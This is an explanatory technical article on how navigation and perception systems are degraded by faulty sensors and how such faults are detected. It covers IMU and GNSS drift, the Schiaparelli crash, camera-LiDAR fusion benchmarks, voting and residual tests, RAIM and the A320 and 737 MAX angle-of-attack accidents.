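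A gyroscope's bias causes a position error because it makes the software subtract gravity in slightly the wrong direction. If the bias is ω around a horizontal axis, the estimated orientation is tilted by ωt after t seconds. This leaves a false sideways acceleration of gωt, and integrating that twice gives a position error of gωt³/6. With a bias of 10 degrees per hour (4.85 × 10⁻⁵ radians per second), the tilt after 60 seconds is only a sixth of a degree, but the position error is about 17 metres.

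| Time without GNSS | Error from a 1 mg accelerometer bias | Error from a 10°/hour gyroscope bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.5 m | 0.1 m |
| 60 s | 18 m | 17 m |
| 2 min | 71 m | 137 m |
| 5 min | 441 m | 2,140 m |

When an outage lasts twice as long, the position error from the accelerometer grows fourfold and the error from the gyroscope grows eightfold. A better accelerometer therefore helps most in a short outage, and a better gyroscope in a long one.

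Cars do better than the table suggests because they can also measure distance by counting wheel rotations. If the tyres' radius is 1% smaller than the software assumes, the measured distance is wrong by 1%. At 20 metres per second, that is an error of 12 metres after a minute. The error grows only in proportion to the distance driven, as long as the wheels don't slip.

### Why the two sensors are paired, and how one can corrupt the other

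A GNSS position may be metres off and often arrives only a few times a second, but under open sky its error doesn't grow with time. The IMU tracks the machine's motion between GNSS positions and during short outages. A Kalman filter combines the two and usually estimates the IMU's biases along with position and velocity. If the position predicted from the IMU keeps drifting from the GNSS position in a ½bt² pattern, the filter attributes the difference to an accelerometer bias b and subtracts that bias from later readings. Cutting the bias from 1 mg to 0.1 mg this way reduces the drift in the first minute of an outage from 18 metres to less than 2.

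The same process can produce a false bias estimate. A changing reflection or a counterfeit signal might make the GNSS position drift gradually until it is 18 metres off after a minute. Even if the accelerometer is perfect, a filter that gives GNSS heavy weight can attribute the discrepancy to an accelerometer bias of 1 mg. If the satellite signals then drop out, the filter continues to correct for a bias that doesn't exist. Its velocity estimate is already wrong by 0.6 metres per second, and after a second minute its position estimate is wrong by 71 metres. The residuals may have stayed small throughout, since the filter adjusted its estimates to match the bad data.

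How easily bad satellite signals corrupt the filter's bias estimate depends on how much the designers let that estimate change. Holding it nearly fixed limits the corruption, but the filter then responds slowly when the real bias shifts as the sensor warms up. The error may persist after good signals return, because the filter has to correct its bias estimate and the receiver may also need time to recover. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases.

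### The loss of Schiaparelli

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander above Mars after the lander's inertial measurement unit (IMU) saturated for about a second. ESA published its inquiry board's report, *ExoMars 2016*, in May 2017.

Shortly after the parachute opened, the lander rotated so quickly that the IMU reached its maximum reading. The rotation was real, according to Spaceflight Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks*, so the sensor was not broken. Lakdawalla (2016) quotes ESA's statement that the saturation lasted longer than expected. Meanwhile, the software treated the maximum reading as the true rotation rate and kept adding it to the lander's estimated orientation. At an illustrative 150 degrees per second, one second of this would turn the estimate by 150 degrees, even if the lander had swung back in the meantime.

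The lander's radar altimeter was working properly. A radar measures distance along its beam, and the software multiplies this by the cosine of the beam's angle from vertical to get the altitude. The cosine is negative for any angle above 90 degrees, so if the software estimates that angle as 150 degrees, a correct reading of 4,000 metres becomes an altitude of −3,464 metres. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* confirms that the wrong orientation estimate, combined with the radar data, gave a position below ground level.

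The lander released its parachute early, fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30 and switched on systems meant for use on the ground. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* explains that the software used altitude and vertical speed to decide when to shut down the thrusters, and a negative altitude met the condition immediately. The lander was still about 3.7 kilometres up. It fell for 34 seconds and hit the ground at about 540 km/h. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* reports that computer simulations clearly reproduced this behaviour when engineers fed in the erroneous data.

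The inquiry found that the computer models of the parachute were inadequate, so the designers had not prepared for such violent motion. But BBC's *Schiaparelli* says the board thought the lander could have survived the mishandled IMU data with other checks in place. The saturation ended within seconds, but the orientation error remained in the software and corrupted every altitude calculated from it. A second sensor was working but didn't help, because the software used the faulty orientation to interpret its readings.

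### Finding a position without satellites

Aircraft and ships can fall back on radio beacons, radar and the view from the window. In a 2025 joint statement, the UN's shipping agency, IMO, and two other UN agencies called on countries to maintain conventional navigation aids for this purpose. Cars and robots more often match their sensor data to a stored map.

With LiDAR, the software shifts and rotates the latest scan until its points lie as close as possible to those in the map. In symbols, it looks for the rotation R and shift t that minimise:

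Σᵢ |R·pᵢ + t − mᵢ|²

Here pᵢ is a point in the scan and mᵢ is the nearest point in the map. On a street with varied buildings, this method can locate a car to within about 10 centimetres. Cameras can do something similar with lane markings, kerbs and signs.

A tunnel blocks satellite signals and also makes map matching unreliable. Its walls look the same along its length, so sliding the scan 5 metres forwards hardly changes how well it fits the map. The match therefore fixes the car's distance from the walls but not its distance along the tunnel. Because the scan fits well everywhere, software that checks only the quality of the fit can't detect the error. A straight motorway between identical noise barriers causes the same problem. On an open plain, there may be too few points to fix the position in any direction, and snow can hide the lane markings that a camera would use. A multi-storey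 car park has plenty of features, but its floors look alike, so the software may match the scan to the wrong one.

Visual odometry works without a map, by tracking distinctive points from one camera image to the next and calculating how the camera moved. Errors accumulate with distance, so an error of 1% amounts to 10 metres per kilometre. A single camera can't tell a small movement past nearby objects from a large movement past distant ones, so it needs an IMU, wheel sensors or a second camera to work out the scale. The method fails in darkness, with blurred images and in front of blank walls. If most of the tracked points lie on a lorry in the next lane, it may calculate the car's motion relative to the lorry rather than to the road.

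A car driving through a 2-kilometre tunnel at 80 km/h has no satellite signal for 90 seconds. With the biases in the table, the IMU alone could drift by almost 100 metres in that time, and wheel sensors with a 1% error would be 20 metres off at the far end. Mapmakers can add emergency doors and signs to the map to give the car something to match. Evenly spaced lamps are less useful, because a match that is off by one lamp fits as well as the right one.

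## How much does one bad sensor damage a system that combines several?

Many detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR data do much worse after losing one sensor than a detector that only ever had the other, though they should be able to do as well. When Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) cut off the LiDAR data to three fusion detectors in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, all three scored 0.0 mAP, although the cameras still worked.

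### Putting two sensors on one grid

Cameras produce flat images, while LiDAR produces scattered 3D points. Many recent detectors convert both to a bird's-eye view (BEV), a grid that covers the ground around the car as seen from above. Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, use 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide, so the grid extends 50 metres to the front, back and sides. A common way to fill such a grid works as follows:

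1. The software sorts the LiDAR points into small boxes, and a neural network turns the points in each box into a list of numbers called features. It then merges the boxes above each ground cell, which leaves one list per cell.
2. A second network computes features for every part of each camera image. An image contains no distances, so the network estimates how likely each distance is. If it gives a patch of red paint a 70% chance of being 20 metres away and a 30% chance of being 21 metres away, it divides the patch's features between those two cells in the same proportion.
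3. The software stacks the two lists in each cell, and a third network combines them. This network also mixes each cell with its neighbours, which helps it correct small errors in position.
4. The last part of the detector turns the combined grid into a list of objects, each with a position, a class and a confidence score.

Two well-known detectors, both called BEVFusion, work roughly this way. After the third step, they have no separate camera result to fall back on.

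### Why a bad stream spoils the result

Suppose the combining network calculates one score for each cell:

score = w_C·c + w_L·l

Here c is 1 if the camera features indicate a car and 0 if they don't, and l is defined the same way for LiDAR. The detector reports a car if the score is above 0.5. Real networks use hundreds of features per cell, but this example is enough to show two ways they go wrong.

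First, a bad sensor can contaminate the shared features. Suppose training has set the camera weight w_C to 0.2 and the LiDAR weight w_L to 0.8. If snowflakes produce false LiDAR points that resemble a car, the score is 0.8 and the detector reports a car, even though the camera has a clear view of an empty road. The damage also spreads because the network mixes neighbouring cells. After two layers that each combine a block of 3 by 3 cells, one bad cell affects an area 2.5 metres across.

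The second is over-reliance on the stronger sensor, which Zhang and colleagues call modality dominance. LiDAR measures distance directly, so a network in training quickly learns to locate objects with it. This leaves few errors for the camera features to correct, so w_C stays low. If the LiDAR later fails, a car that is clearly visible in the camera image scores only 0.2, and the detector misses it.

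Some detectors depend on LiDAR even more directly, because they use its distances to place image features on the grid. Zhang and colleagues tested their own finished detector using only image features placed this way, and without LiDAR it scored 0.0. It scored 31.6 when they instead used image features placed by the camera network's own distance estimates.

### The corruption test sets

Researchers measure these effects by altering clean recordings. Three of the four main test sets build on nuScenes, which contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR.

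| Test set | What it corrupts |
|---|---|
| nuScenes-R | Removes whole cameras or the LiDAR, covers camera lenses, cuts the LiDAR to 4 beams or a 120-degree view, or deletes the points on some objects |
| nuScenes-C | Adds about 20 simulated faults at five severities, including weather, sensor noise, motion blur and misalignment |
| MultiCorrupt | Adds ten kinds of fault at three severities, including fog, missing beams and cameras that are out of step with the LiDAR |
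| Robo3D | Alters LiDAR data only, with weather, outside disturbances and faults inside the sensor |

The description of Robo3D comes from *OmniLiDAR* (2026). These datasets simulate weather by editing the data. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, fog blurs the images, deletes distant LiDAR points and dims the others. Rain deletes points at random and shifts the rest slightly, while snow also adds false points. Night changes only the images.

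### When a sensor disappears

Zhang and colleagues added their own method, Grace-BEV, to three existing detectors. The table gives their mAP scores on nuScenes-R.

| Detector | Both sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| BEVFusion-AD | 68.1 | 0.0 | 57.3 |
| with Grace-BEV | 69.2 | 34.7 | 65.7 |
| GraphBEV | 68.9 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
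| with Grace-BEV | 69.3 | 34.2 | 64.2 |

A camera-only detector that Zhang and colleagues trained as a building block scored 32.6 mAP. Grace-BEV therefore does about as well without LiDAR as cameras alone, which is still only half the normal score. MEFormer, a detector in the same comparison with about twice as many parameters as BEVFusion-MIT, was more robust and kept 41.0 mAP without LiDAR.

MambaFusion does better still. Narayanan and colleagues report that, from a starting mAP of 74.9, it keeps 85.2% without cameras (about 64 points) and 67.3% without LiDAR (about 50 points). It combines eight successive frames, which probably helps it judge distance from images alone, but its networks and training also differ from those of Grace-BEV's detectors.

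The results are more encouraging when a car's cameras face low sun. In the most severe simulated sunlight, the score of DETR3D, a camera-only detector, fell from 34.3 to 18.7, while that of BEVFusion-MIT, which also uses LiDAR, fell from 66.9 to 56.3. The simulation added only a little noise to the LiDAR data, so the LiDAR could make up for most of what the cameras lost.

### Worse than one good sensor

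A fused detector can score lower when its LiDAR has a restricted view than a detector with no LiDAR at all. When Zhang and colleagues narrowed the LiDAR's view to 120 degrees, BEVFusion-MIT scored 20.2, compared with 32.6 for their camera-only detector. Narayanan and colleagues list scores of 24.6 to 27.2 for three older fused detectors with a narrowed LiDAR view, and 41.7 for BEVFormer, which uses only cameras and so isn't affected. MambaFusion scored 46.0 with the narrowed view and about 50 with no LiDAR, though these two numbers come from separate tests.

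Bad camera data can also make a fused system less accurate when its LiDAR is working well. *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) studied panoptic segmentation, in which a network labels every LiDAR point with a class and, for things like cars, with the object it belongs to. The score, panoptic quality, also runs from 0 to 100. The paper compared four fused systems, three existing ones and its own, with LiDAR-only versions of the same systems.

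| System | Built for LiDAR only | Fused, both working | Fused, cameras removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

Training for all four fused systems included examples with missing cameras, yet without cameras the three older systems still scored 4 to 5 points lower than their LiDAR-only versions. Panoptic-FusionNet scored 3.9 points higher than its LiDAR-only version with working cameras, but 5.0 points lower without them.

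In a second test, Mohan and colleagues trained each system on 630 daytime scenes and tested it on 15 real night scenes instead of simulated darkness. The three older fused systems scored 2.1 to 3.1 points below their LiDAR-only versions, while UP-Fuse scored 0.1 points above its own. The sample is small, and four kinds of object never appeared in it. But LiDAR works equally well in the dark, so the older systems most likely scored lower because they kept using dark images.

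### Missing or merely wrong

If no LiDAR data arrives, the car's software can detect the loss and switch to a separate camera-only detector, though this requires storing and maintaining a second network. The 0.0 scores are therefore avoidable, but a silent fault does not trigger the switch.

*SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that averages camera and LiDAR features when both sensors are available and uses one sensor's features unchanged when the other is missing. Without LiDAR, this raised mAP from 1.1 for ordinary BEVFusion to 20.0, and without cameras it raised it from 56.4 to 64.5. The gain was smaller under five kinds of corruption from MultiCorrupt, in which both sensors still deliver data. On average, BEVFusion kept 74.9% of its clean score and the new design kept 76.8%. The new design has no mechanism for excluding a corrupted sensor that still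 delivers data, so it averages that sensor's features with the good one's.

Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Repair Before You Fuse*. They tested MoME, which sends each possible object to a camera network, a LiDAR network or a joint one. MoME scored 71.2 with clean data and 42.4 with no LiDAR, but only 10.8 when simulated crosstalk added false LiDAR points. This result may be specific to MoME or to how they ran it, because crosstalk lowers BEVFusion's published scores by only about a point. They don't explain why MoME's score drops so far.

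### Dropping sensors during training

The simplest remedy for over-reliance is to remove whole sensors at random while the network trains, which researchers call modality dropout. Zhang and colleagues use a 50/25/25 split. Out of every 1,000 training samples, about 500 contain both sensors, 250 contain only camera images and 250 contain only LiDAR points. The average training error is then:

error = 0.5 × E(both) + 0.25 × E(cameras only) + 0.25 × E(LiDAR only)

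With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the simple detector would miss every car in the camera-only samples. Those samples make up a quarter of its training, so they would increase w_C until the camera alone could bring the score above 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues varied the split while keeping the rest of Grace-BEV the same:

| Both / cameras only / LiDAR only | mAP, both sensors | mAP, no LiDAR | mAP, no cameras |
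|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 0 / 50 | 67.8 | 5.2 | 60.8 |
| 50 / 10 / 40 | 68.0 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 67.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

The first row is good evidence of over-reliance on LiDAR. Grace-BEV has a separate camera path but barely used it when LiDAR was missing, unless the model had been trained for that case.

Dropout has a drawback, which also follows from the simple detector. To find a car with either sensor alone, the detector needs both weights above 0.5, for instance 0.6 each. A false camera signal, which was harmless when w_C was 0.2, now makes it report a car that isn't there. When Zhang and colleagues applied dropout to ordinary BEVFusion-MIT, its score with both sensors fell from 66.9 to 56.1, and it still scored only 12.1 without LiDAR. Even its score without cameras fell, from 56.2 to 44.1.

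That loss is probably due partly to how they trained it. Essl and colleagues started from an already trained BEVFusion and trained it further on every scene in all three forms. Their detector's mAP with both sensors rose slightly, from 66.9 to 67.4, but this required three passes through each scene instead of one.

### Routing between expert networks

A fixed set of weights has to suit good and bad LiDAR data alike. Routing lets the weights change with the input. Grace-BEV contains two "experts" that place image features on the grid, one guided by LiDAR distances (A) and one that works from the images alone (B). A small router network looks at the average and maximum of the LiDAR features and picks a number α between 0 and 1:

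image features = α × A + (1 − α) × B

A second component then scales each camera and LiDAR feature up or down before the detector combines them. The weight that the router gives to the LiDAR-guided expert, α, averages 0.81 with clean data and about 0.49 with no LiDAR data, so the expert keeps almost half the weight even when it has nothing to guide it. Zhang and colleagues warn against using α to measure how well the LiDAR is working.

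With dropout alone, BEVFusion-MIT scored 12.1 without LiDAR. Adding the scaling component raised the score to 15.5, adding the router instead raised it to 28.5, and adding both raised it to 32.8.

Grace-BEV adds only 1.2 million parameters on top of 40.8 million, and 0.05 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre graphics chip. Its drawback is that training has to follow a strict order, starting with the camera expert, then the router and scaling component, then everything together. When Zhang and colleagues trained it all at once, it scored 41.6 with both sensors and 4.8 without LiDAR.

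Grace-BEV also chooses one α for the whole scene, so mud on the left side of a LiDAR changes how Grace-BEV places image features on the right side of the scene. *SARFusion* (2026) describes a method that instead chooses a camera, LiDAR or fused branch for each possible object.

### Weighting by estimated uncertainty

In MambaFusion, a small network estimates a variance for each sensor in each cell. Leaving out an additional learned weight, the fused features are:

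F = (F_C/σ_C² + F_L/σ_L²) / (1/σ_C² + 1/σ_L²)

As in a Kalman filter, the source with the smaller variance gets more weight. If the network fails to detect that a camera is faulty and gives it the same variance as the LiDAR, the bad features get half the weight.

The method therefore depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. UP-Fuse learns them from pairs of images, one original and one deliberately damaged. It measures how much the damage changes the image features, and trains a small network to predict that change, d, from the damaged image alone. On the road, it multiplies the camera features by e^(−d), so a predicted change of 0.1 leaves them at about 90% of their original strength, and a change of 3 leaves them at about 5%.

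Mohan and colleagues compared these predictions with the true changes. The correlation was highest, at 0.96, for missing images, which other software could detect anyway. It was 0.73 for simulated fog and 0.64 for altered colours. UP-Fuse also protects only against camera faults. It always passes on the LiDAR features at full strength, so a faulty LiDAR would still corrupt the result.

Weighting doesn't correct misalignment. A camera turned by 1 degree puts an object 50 metres away nearly two grid cells from its true place. Narayanan and colleagues added a component that learns to line up the two grids. With this component, an error of 1 degree and 10 centimetres lowered the nuScenes detection score by 3.2 points instead of 5.3. The score combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed.

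### Repairing features before fusion

Retraining a whole detector is expensive, and the new version needs fresh safety tests. Thai and colleagues instead leave the detector unchanged and insert small networks just before the point where it combines the sensors:

repaired features = F + γ × R(F)

R(F) is a learned correction, scaled by a factor γ. Because γ starts at zero, the detector at first behaves exactly as it did without the correction. Training then increases the correction where it improves detection.

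On KITTI-C, which adds simulated faults to the KITTI recordings, this raised a detector's average score for finding cars from 73.7 to 77.0. In simulated snow the score rose from 34.6 to 54.7, and with clean data it barely changed. Processing time rose from 43.5 to 47 milliseconds per frame.

The gains were much smaller for MoME on nuScenes. Its average score under corruption rose from 62.2 to 63.2, but its clean score fell from 71.2 to 70.7, and it improved on only 11 of 21 faults. With the LiDAR missing entirely, the repaired version did slightly worse than the original, as expected, since the method needs some data to repair. Thai and colleagues trained the correction on simulated faults, so the snow result may not carry over to real snow.

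### How far to trust the scores

Researchers largely choose their own severity levels. *RESBev* (2026) simulates darkness by multiplying an image's brightness by 0.85, 0.325 or 0.3. The second level removes most of the light, and the third is barely darker. An average over these three levels would mostly reflect a detector's performance on very dark images.

Even tests with the same name can produce very different scores. Zhang and colleagues give BEVFusion-MIT's scores in nuScenes-C snow at five severities, which average 28.8. Narayanan and colleagues list BEVFusion at 62.8 for nuScenes-C snow, a published figure that Thai and colleagues describe as an average over five severities. This 34-point gap is far larger than Grace-BEV's gains of 1 to 7 points in simulated weather. Scores for missing sensors agree much better. For BEVFusion without cameras, Zhang and colleagues give 56.2 and Essl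 and colleagues give 56.4.

Ratios can also mislead, because a detector can keep a larger share of its clean score just because that clean score is lower. Repair raised the share of clean mAP that MoME kept on nuScenes-R from 80.1% to 81.4%, but about half of that gain came from the drop in its clean score.

Two studies have compared simulated bad weather with real bad weather. One of them, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), tested many camera networks, trained on clear-weather street scenes, in both conditions. Averaged over all faults, networks that did well on simulated corruption also tended to do well in real bad weather, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, so scores in simulated fog accounted for about 12% of the variation in real fog. A high correlation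 helps researchers choose between networks, but it doesn't show how much worse any of them will perform in bad weather.

*S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how much real and simulated bad weather lower detection scores. The team drove about 700 kilometres around Beijing in winter with a camera, a LiDAR and two radars, then used existing tools to add simulated weather to the clear recordings. A camera detector scored 7.9 for cars in real fog but 23 to 31 in simulated fog. In moderate snow, the LiDAR detector scored higher in the real recordings (58.2) than in the simulated ones (19 to 33).

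These numbers can't separate the effect of the weather from the effect of the scene, because Wang and colleagues recorded the real bad weather in different places from the clear scenes. Simulations may understate the harm to cameras and overstate the harm to LiDAR, but the different scenes could also explain the results. One simulation tool appears to have left the LiDAR data unaltered for snow, and the detector scored 33.2 on that data. If so, 33.2 is in effect a clear-weather score, and the detector did far better in real snow, probably because the snowy scenes contained cars that were easier to detect.

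According to *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021), a rigorous test would need scans of the same objects in the same positions, in both real rain and clear weather. Tests at the British outdoor site mentioned earlier did something similar with fixed reflectors, but they measured raw sensor signals and did not test fused detectors.

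## How can a machine tell that its inputs are wrong?

Silent faults are hard to detect because the software never has the true value to check a reading against. It can only compare the reading with something else, such as another sensor's reading or a prediction.

### Outvoting a faulty sensor

If one altimeter reads 1,000 metres and another reads 1,400, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. If a third reads 1,004 metres, the software can take the median, which is 1,004. The average would be 1,135 metres, because the bad reading pulls it upwards.

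Outvoting f faulty sensors generally requires 2f + 1 sensors in total. The correct sensors then form a majority, and the median of all the readings lies within the range of the correct ones. With only 2f sensors, the f faulty ones could all give the same wrong value and produce a tie. Detecting a fault without locating it takes only f + 1 sensors, since at least one is correct and its reading will differ from the faulty ones.

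These numbers cover the worst case, in which the faulty sensors give the same wrong reading. If their errors are random, two matching readings are already good evidence that both are correct.

Few machines carry three copies of every sensor, so it is useful to know whether sensors that measure different things can check each other. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, answered this for linear systems without noise:

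x(t+1) = A·x(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t)

The state x might contain a car's position and speed, and y contains the sensor readings. A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes what each sensor measures. The error e is zero for a working sensor and can take any value for a corrupted one. The same sensors stay corrupted throughout.

Software can recover a system's state despite any q corrupted sensors if and only if every two different starting states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. If two states differed on only 2q sensors, q of those sensors could match one state and q the other. The data would then fit either state with q faults, and the software couldn't tell which was correct.

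The corrupted sensors must therefore always be fewer than half. Five sensors can tolerate at most two faults, and four can tolerate at most one. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all choices of A and C reach this limit, but real machines can easily be exceptions. For example, a car on a straight road might have one position sensor and two speed sensors. Two states with the same speed but positions 10 metres apart give different readings only on the position sensor, so the software can never detect a constant 10-metre error in that sensor. With three position sensors, the car could tolerate a fault in any one of them.

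Software can identify faulty sensors by looking for the smallest set of them that would explain the data, but this search quickly becomes impractical as sensors are added. Fawzi and colleagues propose minimising the total size of the errors instead, which is much faster but may tolerate fewer faults. When several sensors directly measure a single quantity at one moment, this method gives the median of their readings.

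### Testing a reading against a prediction

Real readings contain noise, so the residual (the measurement minus its predicted value) is almost never zero. The software has to judge whether it is too large to be noise. A Kalman filter already has the numbers for this. If the prediction has variance P and the sensor has variance R, the residual should have variance S = P + R. The test score is:

d² = (measurement − prediction)² / S

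If nothing is wrong and the errors follow a bell curve, this score follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time. A designer who accepts that rate of false alarms sets the threshold at 6.63. For a position in two dimensions, the score combines both residuals and the threshold rises to 9.21.

Suppose a car's predicted position has an uncertainty of 1 metre and its GNSS position has an uncertainty of 2 metres. The variance of the residual is 1² + 2² = 5 square metres. If the GNSS position is 6 metres from the prediction, the score is 6²/5 = 7.2, and the software rejects the reading.

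The 6-metre fault in this example is close to the limit of what the test can detect. The test flags only residuals above about 5.8 metres, and ordinary noise can bring the residual from a 6-metre fault below that threshold, so the test would catch the fault in a single reading only about 54% of the time.

A slow drift is much harder to catch. Suppose the GNSS error grows by 0.2 metres at every step. With these variances, the filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new reading, so the estimate follows the drift about a metre behind. Leaving noise aside, the residual never exceeds 1 metre and the score never exceeds 0.2. After 100 steps, the GNSS position is 20 metres off and the filter's estimate is about 19 metres off, but the test has not flagged any reading.

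Averaging the residuals over many steps makes the drift easier to detect. Over the first 50 steps, the average residual would be about 0.9 metres, while noise alone would typically produce an average of 0.3 metres. A test on that average would catch this drift more often than not, but by then the estimate would be 9 metres off, more than two lane widths.

### How a satellite receiver checks itself

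Satellite receivers can run a similar test without any other sensor. Aviation has used this method, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), for decades. The receiver finds the position and clock error that best fit all the measured distances. It then squares the remaining mismatches, divides each by its expected variance, adds them up and compares the sum with a threshold. With n satellites and four unknowns, the threshold comes from a chi-squared distribution with n − 4 degrees of freedom.

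With five satellites, a navigation receiver can detect a fault but can't identify which satellite caused it, because any four of the distances fit some position perfectly. The receiver needs at least six satellites to identify a bad one and carry on without it.

RAIM also depends on where the satellites are. In the earlier example of a receiver on a straight line between two transmitters, a 20-metre delay from one of them moved the calculated position by 10 metres. Suppose a third transmitter stands behind the second one, on the same side of the receiver. The receiver can now check the second and third signals against each other. But if the first signal is late, all three distances still fit the wrong position exactly, because no other signal comes from that side. RAIM therefore also calculates how large a position error could go undetected with the current satellites. If that error is too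 large for the planned manoeuvre, the crew can't rely on GNSS for it.

Basic RAIM assumes that at most one satellite is faulty, so it can miss the error when several signals are reflections or when a spoofer sends a complete set of false signals that agree with each other.

### When the majority is wrong

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea off Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without protecting its three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Water got into two of the sensors and froze during the flight, and both stuck at almost the same angle. The computers compared the three readings and rejected the correct one because the other two agreed.

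The crew did not know this. They were checking the aircraft at the end of a lease, and they slowed down at low altitude to demonstrate the system that prevents a stall. The system could not respond because the angle it was using never changed. The BEA also found that the crew had not used the speed limits in the test programme and so did not stop the demonstration in time.

A check against a model of how the aircraft flies might have caught the fault. An aircraft that slows down in level flight has to raise its angle of attack to keep the same lift, so two angle-of-attack sensors that don't move as the speed drops are suspect, even if they agree.

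Boeing's 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS, a control function that pushed the nose down when the measured angle was too high, used only one of them on each flight. In October 2018, the sensor in use on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. The 2019 final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee criticised the reliance on a single sensor. In March 2019, a false angle-of-attack reading also activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people.

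Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The comparison doesn't show which sensor is wrong, but that isn't necessary because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. When a function can be switched off safely, f + 1 sensors are enough, but a car travelling at 70 mph can't safely switch off its tracking of the road ahead.

Adding sensors doesn't help if they all depend on the same faulty source. Drasar (2022), in *Perception of the Environment*, gives an example from computer security, in which an intruder takes over the part of an operating system that answers every query about the machine, so all the monitoring programs receive the same false answer. One alternative he mentions is to probe the surroundings and compare the response with a known baseline. For instance, a radar could stop transmitting for random short periods. Any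 "echo" it receives during a pause must come from another source.

### Which faults can a set of tests identify?

A self-driving car can run many comparisons at once, and the pattern of results can point to the faulty part. If the LiDAR and the radar agree with each other but not with the camera, the simplest explanation is a single fault in the camera. But the LiDAR and the radar could also be wrong in the same way, as the two frozen sensors were at Perpignan.

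Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, calculated how many faults such patterns can identify. They studied obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which has separate camera, LiDAR and radar detectors and a fusion step that combines their results. Each of these four outputs can contain three kinds of error: a missed or invented obstacle, an obstacle more than 2.5 metres out of place, or an obstacle with the wrong class. Comparing all six pairs of outputs for each kind of error gives 18 tests.

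A set of tests is κ-diagnosable if its results always identify the faults correctly, provided there are no more than κ of them. For the 18 tests, κ depends on how far the designer can trust a pass:

| When a test might wrongly pass | Faults it can always identify |
|---|---|
| Never | up to 5 |
| Only if everything it compares is faulty | up to 3 |
| Whenever anything it compares is faulty | 0 |

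The bottom row is the most realistic. The test for missed obstacles only counts the obstacles that each detector reports in the area both can see. If the camera misses a pedestrian and also reports a car that isn't there, the count is still right and the test passes. The zero means no guarantee remains, though the tests may still identify many faults.

Antonante and colleagues therefore also tried a probabilistic method, which learns from simulated drives how often each test is wrong and then looks for the most likely set of faults. It found 67% of the faults, and 85% of the faults it reported were real. At the simpler task of deciding whether there was any fault, it was right 77% of the time, compared with 89% for a crude rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed.

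In another simulation, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. But when the deer left the radar's field of view, the camera and LiDAR both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. A planner that took the end of the alarm to mean the road was clear could have sped up towards the deer.

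### Learning what normal data look like

Other monitors need no second sensor. An out-of-distribution detector measures how far new data lie from the data that a neural network saw in training. In one common version, the software takes the features f that the network extracts from a new image and calculates:

distance = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the average of the training features and Σ describes how they vary together. This score has the same form as the chi-squared score for several residuals, with the training average in place of a prediction. Other methods run several networks on the same image and measure how much their outputs differ.

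A monitor that only looks for unusual data can flag correct inputs and miss faulty ones. A carnival float may look unlike anything in the training set even though the camera is working, while a frozen image of an empty road looks normal. Simpler software can catch the frozen image by comparing consecutive frames. Noise makes any two real frames slightly different, so two identical frames in a row suggest that the camera is stuck. Other monitors learn from labelled examples of bad data, as Tesla's degradation detection system appears to do at least in part.

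In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) estimate how much a good monitor helps. Virtual sensing uses existing sensors to estimate something that is hard to measure, such as a racing car's sideways speed, which can be estimated from its other motion data. Their benchmark covers nine datasets, including ones on battery charge, tyre temperature and heart rate. They corrupted one sensor at a time with ten kinds of fault at 20 levels of severity.

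Sensors stuck at a fixed value increased the error most, by 92% on average, while mild clipping of extreme values increased it by only 7%. Every model tested did worse under at least one fault than always guessing the average of the training data. The model that was most accurate with clean data had the largest increase in error, more than doubling on average.

One of the models had been trained with randomly missing sensors, much like the modality dropout described in the previous section. Undetected faults raised its error by 48%. When a perfect monitor identified the faulty sensor and the software replaced that sensor's readings with their usual average, the error rose by only 3%.

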